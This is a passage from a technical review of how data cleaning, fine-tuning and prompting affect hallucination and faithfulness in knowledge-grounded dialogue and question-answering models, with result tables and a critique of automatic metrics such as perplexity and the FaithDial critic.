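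Of CTRL's replies, 36.0% were entailed, but another 42.0% were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human replies. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large parts of the snippet with little regard for what the other person had said. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both entailed and cooperative, compared with 11.7% of GPT-2's, 12.7% of DoHA's and 24.1% of the human ones.

Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons why a model might go beyond its source more than its training data does, but did not test them. One is that their models used nucleus sampling, which picks each next token at random from the most likely candidates. A later experiment supports this explanation. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, prompted Llama-2-7B to reply to similar conversations. It scored 86.9 on an automatic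 measure of faithfulness when it always chose the most likely token, and 79.7 with nucleus sampling.

### Rewriting the conversations

The audit never changed the data while keeping the model fixed, so it could not separate their effects. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) varied the data alone. They hired crowdworkers to rewrite 5,649 conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia* so that the wizard kept to the snippet.

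The workers had to replace unsupported content with a paraphrase of the snippet, and an automatic check prevented them from copying it. If the snippet did not answer the other person's question, the wizard had to admit not knowing the answer and then offer other information from the snippet. Workers also added content to generic replies and rewrote uncooperative ones to respond to what the other person had said. They changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. To keep the conversations coherent, they also changed 28.1% of the other speakers' messages.

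In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs, and the snippet describes how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore. The wizard originally replied that it loved surfing. In the rewritten reply, it explains that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathizes with the person's fear of sharks, and paraphrases the snippet.

Three other workers judged 500 rewritten replies and found 94.4% faithful. The paper's formal definition requires the snippet to entail the whole reply, but a snippet describing surfing can't entail a speaker's statement that it is a bot. The workers must therefore have applied a looser rule.

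### The same models on cleaned data

Dziri and colleagues then trained the same models on either the original or the rewritten conversations, and tested both versions on rewritten conversations not used in training. The automatic percentages below come from the FaithDial critic, a classifier trained to distinguish unsupported human replies from faithful and rewritten ones. For the human percentages, three people rated each of 200 replies per model. T5 is an encoder-decoder model from Google, and loss truncation is a training method that ignores the examples a model fits worst, on the assumption that they are bad.

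| Model | Critic, original data | Critic, cleaned data | People, original data | People, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.1% | 5.8% | not rated | not rated |
| DoHA | 53.2% | 4.9% | not rated | not rated |
| T5 | 46.5% | 4.3% | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| T5 with CTRL | 45.2% | 5.7% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| T5 with loss truncation | 41.4% | 4.0% | 42.5% | 24.2% |

According to the human raters, cleaning the data more than halved T5's rate of hallucination, even though the cleaned training set was only about a third as large as the original. The training conversations therefore caused much of the problem, but not all of it. After training on data in which only about 5.6% of replies contained unsupported content, T5 still added such content in 23.2% of its own replies. The two figures come from different raters, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model itself contributes.

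T5 trained on FaithDial also hallucinated less on other datasets. On the original *Wizard of Wikipedia* test set, human raters found hallucination in 24.2% of its replies, compared with 48.0% for T5 trained on the original data. On TopicalChat, its rate was 41.0%, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, its rate was 48.4%, compared with 68.4% for T5 trained on CMU-DoG. Its rates on these last two datasets are still high, so learning to keep to one-sentence Wikipedia snippets only partly prepared the model for longer and more varied texts.

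For T5 trained on cleaned data, the critic flagged less than a fifth as many replies as people did. The critic was trained on the same rewritten replies as T5, so it may have classified replies as faithful because of their style. A similar overlap between training data and detector weakened the HaluEval experiment described earlier. On other datasets, the critic erred in both directions. It flagged 21.8% of the FaithDial-trained T5's replies on CMU-DoG, where people flagged 48.4%, and 59.3% on TopicalChat, where people flagged 41.0%.

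### Does clean data suffice?

Later models scored even better with the critic. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5, a version of T5 already tuned to follow instructions, on FaithDial. The critic flagged only 0.3% of its replies.

Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, suspected that such models had learned to paraphrase the snippet and ignore the conversation. When they removed the whole conversation from the input of GODEL, a model trained on FaithDial, the hallucination rate measured by the critic fell from 0.3% to 0.0%.

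They then rewrote 1,080 FaithDial examples so that each snippet contained one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one example, a user mentions early on that their sister is a baker in France, and later asks which other country would suit her. The snippet gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, and the reply should suggest Germany because she is already in France. In the easy version, the last question mentions France again. In the hard version, the model has to remember France from earlier in the conversation.

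Human annotators gave each reply a single label. The table shows the main results, with the easy version first in each cell. The prompted models received three worked examples.

| Model | Correct | Answers, but adds unsupported content | Repeats the whole snippet or only the irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 23% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 69% / 69% |
| GODEL, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 21% / 13% | 0% / 1% | 66% / 67% |
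| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 36% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 52% / 54% |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 26% / 13% | 34% / 37% | 12% / 9% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 71% / 64% | 18% / 14% | 5% / 9% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 66% / 56% | 18% / 13% | 3% / 7% |

Fine-tuning on FaithDial almost eliminated unsupported additions, but the fine-tuned models usually failed to answer the question. The two versions of Llama-2-7B show this trade-off most clearly because they started from the same model. The fine-tuned version gave more replies that were fully correct. But if we also count replies that answered the question and added something, the prompted version answered 60% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, compared with 36% and 27% for the fine-tuned version. The prompted version also made serious errors much more often, such as contradictions and replies unrelated to the question (21% and 32%,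 against 1%).

Ghaddar and colleagues concluded that FaithDial teaches models to ignore the conversation. The problem seems broader than forgetting earlier turns, because the small fine-tuned models got fewer than a quarter of the easy questions right, and those questions need no memory of the conversation. Part of the cause may be that FaithDial's snippets were not designed to include a distracting fact, so training gave the models few examples of choosing between facts. The critic almost entirely missed the failure, flagging 0.6% of GODEL's replies to the hard questions but 16.0% of the correct human-written replies.

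Daheim and colleagues improved faithfulness without rewriting the training conversations. They started with a Flan-T5 fine-tuned on the original *Wizard of Wikipedia*, trained a copy of it further on replies that FaithDial's annotators had identified as hallucinated, and calculated how each weight had changed. They then subtracted these changes from the first model, giving more emphasis to those that mattered most for hallucination. Three annotators judged 72.3% of the first model's replies to be fully supported. When Daheim and colleagues combined the subtraction with CTRL's control codes, the share rose to 96.8%. But cooperativeness fell from 1.74 to 1.50 on a three-point scale, and the replies paraphrased the snippet less.

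More recent work gives mixed evidence on clean data. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, fine-tuned small models on conversations that cite their sources and reported a hallucination rate of 0.0% for some of them. That figure comes from an automatic entailment test, and Pandya calls for human evaluation, which the critic's record shows is necessary. *RAC* (2026), which trains models to ask clarifying questions during a search, found that a model fine-tuned on grounded data still invented details, and added preference training to reduce them. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) reports that, in product question answering, training on answers written by a language model can lead to less hallucination than training on answers written by crowdworkers. Human editing on the scale of FaithDial may therefore not be the only way to get suitable data.

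### Should a chatbot add opinions and small talk?

One objection to all of these counts is that good conversation partners do more than relay facts from a document. They share opinions, react to each other's news and talk about themselves. If a chatbot loses points for doing the same, the most faithful chatbot may be dull. CTRL's copied replies and the drop in cooperativeness that Daheim and colleagues measured both support this worry. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) treats the problem as a general conflict between fitting a reply to the conversation and keeping it attributable to the source.

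*FaithDial* provides limited evidence against the objection. On a scale from 1 to 4, T5's cooperativeness score rose from 2.97 to 3.63 after training on the cleaned data, and its engagingness score rose from 1.72 to 2.33. But raters scored these qualities only for replies they had judged faithful, so the results do not show whether people would have preferred a warm reply with an invented anecdote. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial-trained model scored lower than the one trained on TopicalChat's own conversations, both for cooperativeness (3.07 against 3.53) and for engagingness (2.20 against 2.56).

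The objection is stronger for people than for machines, because a wizard who claimed to love surfing may have been telling the truth, while a chatbot that makes the same claim is not. One T5 model trained on the original data told a user asking about paramedics that it was a nurse and found the hospital tiring. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, had people rate about 900 short exchanges from nine sources. In some sources commonly used to train chatbots, raters considered 20–30% of the utterances impossible for a machine, and it made little difference whether they imagined a digital assistant or a humanoid robot. *Mirages* (2023) argues that emotional language from a chatbot also encourages people to treat it as human. A personal remark can therefore mislead a user even though it isn't a claim about the topic.

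Avoiding invented experiences still leaves room for conversation. FaithDial's rules allowed the wizard to ask questions, invite the user's opinion and express sympathy when the user mentioned something very unfortunate. Part of the conflict also depends on how a model chooses its words. Yang and colleagues calculated a score for every possible next token $y_t$ twice, once with the snippet $k$ and once with only the conversation $x$, and combined the two:

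$$p(y_t) = \operatorname{softmax}\big[\alpha\, \text{logit}(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t}) + (1-\alpha)\, \text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ increases when the two sets of predictions differ sharply, since this suggests a conflict between the snippet and the model's parametric knowledge. When they are similar, the model can phrase its reply more freely. With an additional step that favors tokens close to the snippet, Llama-2-7B scored 90.8 for faithfulness on FaithDial, up from 86.9 when it always chose the most likely token, and its diversity score rose from 31.4 to 35.6. Not every measure of expressiveness improved, but the result shows that replies can become more faithful without becoming more repetitive.

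## Fine-tuning and prompting compared across four kinds of dialogue

Ghaddar and colleagues compared fine-tuned and prompted versions of Llama-2-7B on only one kind of conversation, and always gave the model a snippet. In *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2024) at the University of Trento adapted two models to four kinds of dialogue, both by prompting and by fine-tuning. They tested each version with no documents, with three retrieved documents, and with the gold document. Fine-tuning and retrieval could therefore be combined in this experiment, although the title presents them as alternatives.

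### Two models and four datasets

The models were Llama-2-Chat and Mistral-Instruct, which have 7 billion weights each. Both had already had chat training.

| Kind of dialogue | Dataset | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-domain | DailyDialog: 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English | None |
| Knowledge-grounded | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | About 61 Wikipedia passages per turn |
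| Task-oriented | Ninth Dialogue System Technology Challenge: 9,000 dialogues in which a user asks for help with hotels, restaurants, taxis and the like | 2,900 answers to frequently asked questions |
| Question answering | NarrativeQA: 47,000 questions about books and films | 1,572 plot summaries |

Alghisi and colleagues fine-tuned the models using LoRA with a rank of 32. For prompting, they wrote three candidate instructions for each kind of dialogue, one of them empty, and kept whichever worked best on development data. None included a worked example, and those for task-oriented dialogue never mentioned the documents, although some of those for *Wizard of Wikipedia* and NarrativeQA did. More careful prompts might therefore have improved the prompted models' results, especially in task-oriented dialogue.

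The search program, an off-the-shelf one that compares embeddings, performed worst on the 2,900 service answers. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, it seldom found the exact gold sentence, but it returned a sentence from the same paragraph more than 69% of the time.

### What the annotators found

Alghisi and colleagues recruited 75 annotators through the crowdwork platform Prolific, gave each of them five dialogues, and approved the work of 65 after quality checks. Annotators judged whether a reply was contextualized, meaning that it referred to the earlier conversation, and whether it was appropriate as the next turn. Question answering has no earlier conversation, so there "contextualized" meant that the answer referred to the gold document, and annotators also judged whether the answer was valid, meaning that it contained the right information to answer the question. Agreement between annotators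 was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, but most of the models' replies had only one annotator each.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of replies that were contextualized. The second is the percentage that were appropriate or, for question answering, valid.

| Model | Supplied knowledge | Knowledge-grounded | Task-oriented | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
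| Llama-2, prompted | None | 70 / 70 | 70 / 60 | 50 / 10 |
| | Retrieved | 75 / 75 | 65 / 45 | 70 / 35 |
| | Gold | 90 / 85 | 40 / 45 | 90 / 80 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | None | 60 / 65 | 70 / 60 | 15 / 15 |
| | Retrieved | 65 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 45 / 45 |
| | Gold | 80 / 65 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 75 |
| Mistral, prompted | None | 80 / 85 | 70 / 65 | 20 / 20 |
| | Retrieved | 75 / 65 | 65 / 60 | 40 / 25 |
| | Gold | 90 / 70 | 55 / 55 | 75 / 80 |
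| Mistral, fine-tuned | None | 90 / 80 | 85 / 80 | 25 / 20 |
| | Retrieved | 95 / 85 | 85 / 90 | 30 / 40 |
| | Gold | 80 / 65 | 75 / 70 | 70 / 70 |
| Human replies | | 80 / 85 | 95 / 95 | 90 / 90 |

Gold knowledge, meaning the right document, had its largest effect on question answering, where it mattered far more than fine-tuning. It raised the share of valid answers from 10% to 80% for prompted Llama-2 and from 15% to 75% for fine-tuned Llama-2, with similar gains for Mistral. Retrieved summaries helped much less.

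In task-oriented dialogue, documents made the prompted models' replies worse. With the gold document, only 40% of prompted Llama-2's replies referred to the conversation, down from 70% without any document. Fine-tuned Llama-2 improved with documents on both measures. Fine-tuned Mistral's replies were appropriate 90% of the time with retrieved documents, 80% with no document and 70% with the gold document.

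On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, prompting looked slightly better for Llama-2 and fine-tuning slightly better for Mistral. In open-domain dialogue, which had no documents, fine-tuning made the replies worse. The share of contextualized replies fell from 85% to 45% for Llama-2 and from 90% to 55% for Mistral, and the share of appropriate replies fell by 30 points for both. Annotators also found fewer of the fine-tuned replies grammatically correct (65%, against 95% for the prompted models). Llama-2 and Mistral were already good at small talk, and training on short dialogues for language learners apparently made them worse at it.

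### How many replies is this based on?

Alghisi and colleagues do not state how many replies annotators judged in each condition, but the percentages suggest it was 20. All 132 percentages from the human evaluation, including those for grammar in the appendix, are multiples of 5, as they would be if each of 20 replies counted for 5 percentage points. With 40 replies, about half of the percentages should have ended in 2.5 or 7.5.

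Twenty is a small sample. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ replies:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For $\hat p = 0.85$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from 64% to 95%. Two conditions with scores near 70% would have to differ by about 28 points, or six replies, before chance became an unlikely explanation. (If annotators judged replies to the same 20 dialogues in every condition, comparisons would be somewhat more precise than this.)

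The effect of gold knowledge on question answering easily passes this test. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning when the gold document is supplied does not, because 80% against 75% is a difference of one reply, and 80% against 70% is a difference of two. The finding that fine-tuning harmed open-domain dialogue is fairly secure, since the harm appeared in both models and on both measures.

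In the combined results of the two models for task-oriented dialogue, 34 of 40 fine-tuned replies were appropriate with retrieved documents, compared with 21 of 40 prompted ones. With gold documents, the counts were 31 and 20. The advantage of fine-tuning here is probably real. The evidence that documents hurt the prompted models is weaker. Their contextualized replies fell from 28 of 40 without documents to 19 of 40 with gold ones, which is a borderline difference, and their appropriate replies fell only from 25 to 20.

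On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, prompting and fine-tuning never differ by more than 20 points when the model and the documents are the same. Alghisi and colleagues concluded that the best technique depends on both the base model and the kind of dialogue. The dependence on the kind of dialogue is well supported, but the evidence for dependence on the base model comes largely from these smaller differences, which could be due to chance.

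### What "hallucinated" meant in each kind of dialogue

Annotators also gave reasons for their negative judgments. They could judge a reply not contextualized because it was generic or hallucinated, and not appropriate because it was incoherent. For task-oriented dialogue, Alghisi and colleagues added "unhelpful" as a reason. They reported these reasons for the models with gold knowledge and, in open-domain dialogue, for the models without any documents. The changes below are in percentage points of all replies.

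| Kind of dialogue | Change in hallucinated replies after fine-tuning | Other changes after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-domain | About 30 points more | About 25 points more incoherent; a few generic |
| Knowledge-grounded | Slightly fewer for Llama-2, more for Mistral | Slightly more incoherent for Llama-2; a few generic |
| Task-oriented | 10 points fewer | About 20 points fewer incoherent; for Llama-2, also 15 points fewer generic and 10 points fewer unhelpful |
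| Question answering | Fewer for Llama-2, no change for Mistral | More generic |

In the first three kinds of dialogue, "hallucinated" meant that the reply was inconsistent with the conversation so far, so most of the second column doesn't measure how well each model kept to its documents. If a user says they are vegetarian and the model recommends a steakhouse, that counts as a hallucination even if the steakhouse is in the supplied document. Inventing a free parking space at a vegetarian restaurant doesn't count, because nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

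Annotators compared the reply with the gold document only in question answering. Even there, the category covered only answers that were inconsistent with the document, so it could miss unsupported additions that didn't contradict the document. Annotators also chose a reason only for answers they had already judged not contextualized, so they might never have given one for an answer that drew on the document but added an invented detail.

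The counts in question answering were also very small. When prompted Llama-2 was given the gold document, annotators considered 90% of its answers contextualized. If there were 20 answers, at most two could have been hallucinated, and the reported improvement from fine-tuning was one or two answers. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about the value of the right document for answering questions, but very little about whether fine-tuning reduces unsupported content.

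### Which parts of the input influenced the reply

To find out whether the models were using the documents at all, Alghisi and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It starts from an uninformative baseline input $x'$, moves in small steps to the real input $x$, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part on the way. For part $i$ of the input and a model output $F$ (here, the score of a token in the reply),

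$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Alghisi and colleagues took the quarter of input tokens that contributed most and calculated how they were distributed across the instruction, the topic (or, in task-oriented dialogue, a summary of the user's requirements), the conversation and the documents. They adjusted for segment length so that a long document would not rank first merely because it had more tokens.

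Fine-tuning increased the documents' share in all four comparisons. But part of the increase occurs because the shares add up to 100% and only the prompted models had an instruction, which took up some of that total. The middle column of the table excludes the instruction's share and rescales the rest, which gives a rough but fairer comparison.

| Documents' share of the influential tokens | Prompted | Prompted, leaving out the instruction | Fine-tuned |
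|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, knowledge-grounded | 33.6% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2, task-oriented | 38.0% | 51.4% | 64.8% |
| Mistral, knowledge-grounded | 16.1% | 16.1% | 23.5% |
| Mistral, task-oriented | 9.5% | 30.8% | 56.4% |

The increase is only 4 points for Llama-2 on *Wizard of Wikipedia* but remains substantial in task-oriented dialogue, where the fine-tuned models also did better in the human evaluation. Prompted Mistral gave by far the most weight to its instruction in that setting, and the instruction did not mention the documents. The paper lists no instruction share for prompted Mistral on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, presumably because the empty instruction worked best.

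A larger share doesn't mean a model used the document well. Fine-tuned Mistral's replies in task-oriented dialogue were less appropriate with the gold document than without it, even though the document had the largest influence. Knowledge F1 measures the word overlap between a reply and the gold sentence. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, fine-tuned Llama-2 scored 76.2% and fine-tuned Mistral 68.4% when they received that sentence, compared with about 26% for the prompted models and 37.8% for the human wizards. The fine-tuned models evidently copied much of the sentence, and annotators considered only 65% of their replies appropriate. Heavy copying also made CTRL's replies uncooperative in Dziri and colleagues' experiments.

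### Why perplexity favored fine-tuning

The main automatic measure in the study was perplexity, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the reply that a human actually wrote. For a human reply with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ and an input $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning gave lower, and therefore better, perplexity than prompting in every comparison. The table gives the results with gold knowledge, except for open-domain dialogue, which used no documents.

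| Kind of dialogue | Llama-2, prompted | Llama-2, fine-tuned | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain | 64.1 | 5.7 | 14.2 | 6.4 |
| Knowledge-grounded | 24.4 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Task-oriented | 23.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Question answering | 298.2 | 5.0 | 16.7 | 4.9 |

Annotators disagreed with this ranking most clearly in open-domain dialogue, where fine-tuned Llama-2 had 11 times lower perplexity but people found its replies much worse. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts someone else's reply, not the quality of the reply it would write itself. Fine-tuning trains the model to make these predictions, using human replies from the same dataset. The model learns the typical length, openings and phrases of those replies, which lowers perplexity without making its own replies any better.

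Question answering is an extreme case because the human answers in NarrativeQA average only 4.26 tokens. Suppose the correct answer is a four-token name. A model fine-tuned to give bare answers assigns each token a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1. A prompted model that usually begins its answers with "In the story" gives the first token of the name a probability of 0.001 and the other three 0.9 each. Its perplexity is $(0.001 \times 0.9^3)^{-1/4} \approx 6.1$, although both models would give the user the same name.

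In task-oriented dialogue, giving fine-tuned Llama-2 the gold document did not lower its perplexity (3.12, against 3.06 without documents). Alghisi and colleagues traced a similar result for BLEU, which measures how closely a reply's word sequences match the human one, to an 82% overlap between the documents used in training and in testing. A model fine-tuned without documents could learn many of the answers from the training replies. On turns that needed a document found only in the test set, the gold document roughly doubled BLEU, from 4.3 to 8.5 for Llama-2 and from 5.8 to 10.6 for Mistral. The overlap may also have helped the fine-tuned models in the human evaluation. If so, their advantage in task-oriented dialogue would be smaller for a business whose documents change often.

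The perplexity results have influenced how others describe the study. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Oracle Has Spoken* that the study shows a greater improvement from fine-tuning than from prompting. The perplexity scores support this, but the annotators consistently preferred fine-tuning only in task-oriented dialogue.

### Fine-tuned GPT-2 against prompted GPT-3.5

A later experiment on real customer service gives some support to the result for task-oriented dialogue. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems*, used about 3,000 annotated conversations between a mobile phone company's customers and staff. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the conversations together with passages retrieved by their search program, and compared it with a prompted GPT-3.5 that used the same program. Both models are older than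 Llama-2.

They argued that a general model may not understand a company's own terms, even when given the right passage. In their example, a customer asks why they were charged for extra data. The customer's plan includes "directional flow", data that only certain apps can use, and the customer had used other apps. The prompted model did not recognize the term and missed the explanation.

Cai and colleagues measured the inform rate, which is how often the reply gave the information the customer had asked for. In the agent version, the model first decides whether to search, and if so, whether to search the products, the frequently asked questions or the customer's records.

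| System | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, five examples | GPT-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Retrieval | 6.3% | 5.9% | 14.5% |
| Agent | 3.3% | 8.2% | 14.7% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the inform rate with retrieval, even though GPT-2 is a much weaker model, so its general ability can't explain the advantage. All of these systems would still be useless in practice. Search was a large part of the problem, since the top result for a product question was correct only 4.9% of the time. Giving the fine-tuned model gold knowledge at test time raised its inform rate to 39.2%, a larger gain than fine-tuning had produced. This agrees with what Alghisi and colleagues found in question answering.

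Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on gold passages and tested it on retrieved ones. This was slightly worse than training on retrieved passages (12.7% against 14.5%), probably because the gold training data included no wrong passages. The study had no human evaluation, and the inform rate does not measure how often a reply added something that the passages did not contain.

### Word overlap and human preference in newer models

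Automatic measures and people also disagree in experiments with newer models. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) introduces KEDiT, a method that compresses retrieved text into 16 vectors and trains a small add-on so that Llama-3-8B can use them. The paper compares KEDiT with Llama-3-8B only prompted with the retrieved text. On familiar topics in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, KEDiT had a word-overlap F1 of 22.5% with the human reply, compared with 17.1% for the prompted model.

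This is doubtful evidence for fine-tuning, because in the same table a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned with LoRA and given no documents scored 20.5%, also above the prompted model that had them. The same happened on unfamiliar topics and on a set of conversations about recent medical research. Fine-tuning can't have taught the model the contents of articles it had never been given, so much of the advantage must come from matching the style of the reference replies. Twelve graduate students rated KEDiT's replies as more relevant and informative than those of other fine-tuned models, but they did not rate the prompted model.

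Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, had people judge both fine-tuned and prompted models. They fine-tuned nine models with 1 to 8 billion weights on synthetic conversations with a bank, and compared them with three prompted commercial models. The models were given a summary of the conversation so far, but no documents. Six of the nine fine-tuned models scored higher than GPT-4.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. The best, Qwen-3-4B, scored 0.396, against 0.304 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored lower even though Cooray and colleagues had used it to polish the reference answers.

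Three evaluators then rated 500 replies from each of eight models without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4.1 averaged 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B, the best fine-tuned model in this evaluation, averaged 4.15, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.19. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.2-3B was wider on whether the reply suited the task (4.29 against 3.72).

This may not contradict the earlier results for task-oriented dialogue, where fine-tuning did better, because Cooray and colleagues compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones and did not test the small models with prompting alone. Fine-tuning may well have improved the small models without making up for the difference in size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but a developer choosing between a small fine-tuned model and a commercial one can use it directly.

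The winning entry in a 2026 contest also suggests that prompted models can do very well without task-specific training. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that came first among 26 teams at answering the last question in a conversation from supplied passages. The system generates replies with seven models and two styles of prompt, then uses GPT-4o-mini to select the best reply to each question. It scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the best baseline. However, the system did not rely only on prompting, because one of the seven models, with 7 billion weights, had been adapted to the domain.

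### Unsupported content in newer models

Few of the newer studies measure unsupported content directly, and their findings on fine-tuning conflict. Pandya found that the share of Mistral-7B's replies flagged by an automatic entailment test fell from 7.8% to 1.0% after training on replies with citations. Llama-3.2-1B also had a low rate, but this was because it avoided specific claims, and it did not cite its passages.

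Other kinds of fine-tuning have increased unsupported content. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested models adapted to financial text. When the input contained no absolute figures, automatic rules flagged invented figures at rates of 96.7% and 90.0% for two fine-tuned models, against 0% for the base model. Supplying figures helped only partly, with rates of 58.8% to 90.0% for one model and 85.0% to 95.0% for the other. The rates with supplied figures are less certain because the rules also flagged figures that the base model had copied correctly from its input.

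Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models, which had no previous chat training, on three general chat datasets. An automatic groundedness score, which reflects how far a reply draws on the supplied context, fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for the largest model, while scores for naturalness and coherence rose. The lower groundedness score doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented more, because Pythia tends to repeat its prompt before chat training, and repeated text overlaps heavily with the context. Some prompts also included no context.

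In the most informative recent comparison, *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) tested writing from supplied facts rather than dialogue. They gave models a short list of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and asked for a text that expresses them. Every model received gold knowledge, and the text was supposed to contain nothing else. They fine-tuned T5-large and a newer relative, T5-Gemma2, and prompted four recent models with three worked examples. Two judge models then checked each text for unsupported facts, incorrect names or values, and incorrect relations. The table shows how often each judge found at least one of these problems on WebNLG17, one of the three datasets.

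| Model | Flagged by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Flagged by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B, prompted | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted | 4.5% | 2.4% |

Measures of overlap with the human texts again gave different results, with T5-large first or tied for first on nearly all of them for this dataset. According to the DeepSeek judge, T5-large failed on 8% of texts with one or two input facts and 26% of those with four or more. The prompted models are far larger than T5-large, which may explain much of their advantage.

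Priyanka and colleagues then checked the judges by having one author read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra had written from the same 110 inputs. A second author settled the doubtful cases. They counted 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's as unfaithful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T5-large mostly garbled names and values or got relations wrong. It also left out at least one fact in 11 texts, while Nemotron did so in one. All nine of Nemotron's failures were plausible additions that the input did not support.

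The judges caught nearly all of T5-large's garbled names and wrong relations but only one of the 12 unsupported additions by the two models. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged two of Nemotron's texts, neither of which was among the nine that people had found unfaithful. The second author could see the judges' explanations when settling disputes, which would, if anything, have made the judges look better. The low error rates that the judges gave prompted models therefore show that these models rarely contradict the source or garble its names, but they are weak evidence of how often the models add unsupported content.

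## Question answering when the passages contain the answer and when they do not

With short factual questions, researchers can check separately whether a reply is correct and whether the supplied passages support it. They can also remove the answer from the passages and test whether the model detects that it is missing. Alghisi and colleagues found that giving a model the right document improved answers about books and films far more than fine-tuning did, but they did not study whether models decline to answer.

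### Four prompted models and a fine-tuned reader

In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) compared prompted models with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes each passage separately and then writes one answer from all of them. They used a separate fine-tuned FiD model for each dataset, each with 220 million weights. The prompted models were GPT-3.5, Flan-T5 with 11 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-Chat and Alpaca. These received an instruction, the passages and the question, but no worked examples. Flan-T5 is a borderline case because its general instruction training included questions from two of the three datasets.

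Flan-T5 had been trained on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. It had not been trained on the third dataset, TopiOCQA, whose questions come up during a conversation. Reference answers average about two words in the first two datasets and eleven in TopiOCQA. The prompted models received four or eight retrieved passages, while FiD received up to 100.

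In the table, the first number in each cell is the word-overlap F1 between the reply and the reference answer. The second is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, fine-tuned | 53.9 / 54.5 | 60.2 / 60.6 | 58.5 / 61.6 |
| Flan-T5, prompted | 50.6 / 54.0 | 71.1 / 71.3 | 43.2 / 52.5 |
| Alpaca, prompted | 19.5 / 48.8 | 33.5 / 57.5 | 26.7 / 43.4 |
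| GPT-3.5, prompted | 16.2 / 58.0 | 22.5 / 66.8 | 34.3 / 67.4 |
| Llama-2, prompted | 9.8 / 59.3 | 15.2 / 69.8 | 22.8 / 61.4 |

Fine-tuned FiD has a far higher F1 score than GPT-3.5 on all three datasets, but GPT-3.5's recall is higher on each, by 3.5 to 6.2 points.

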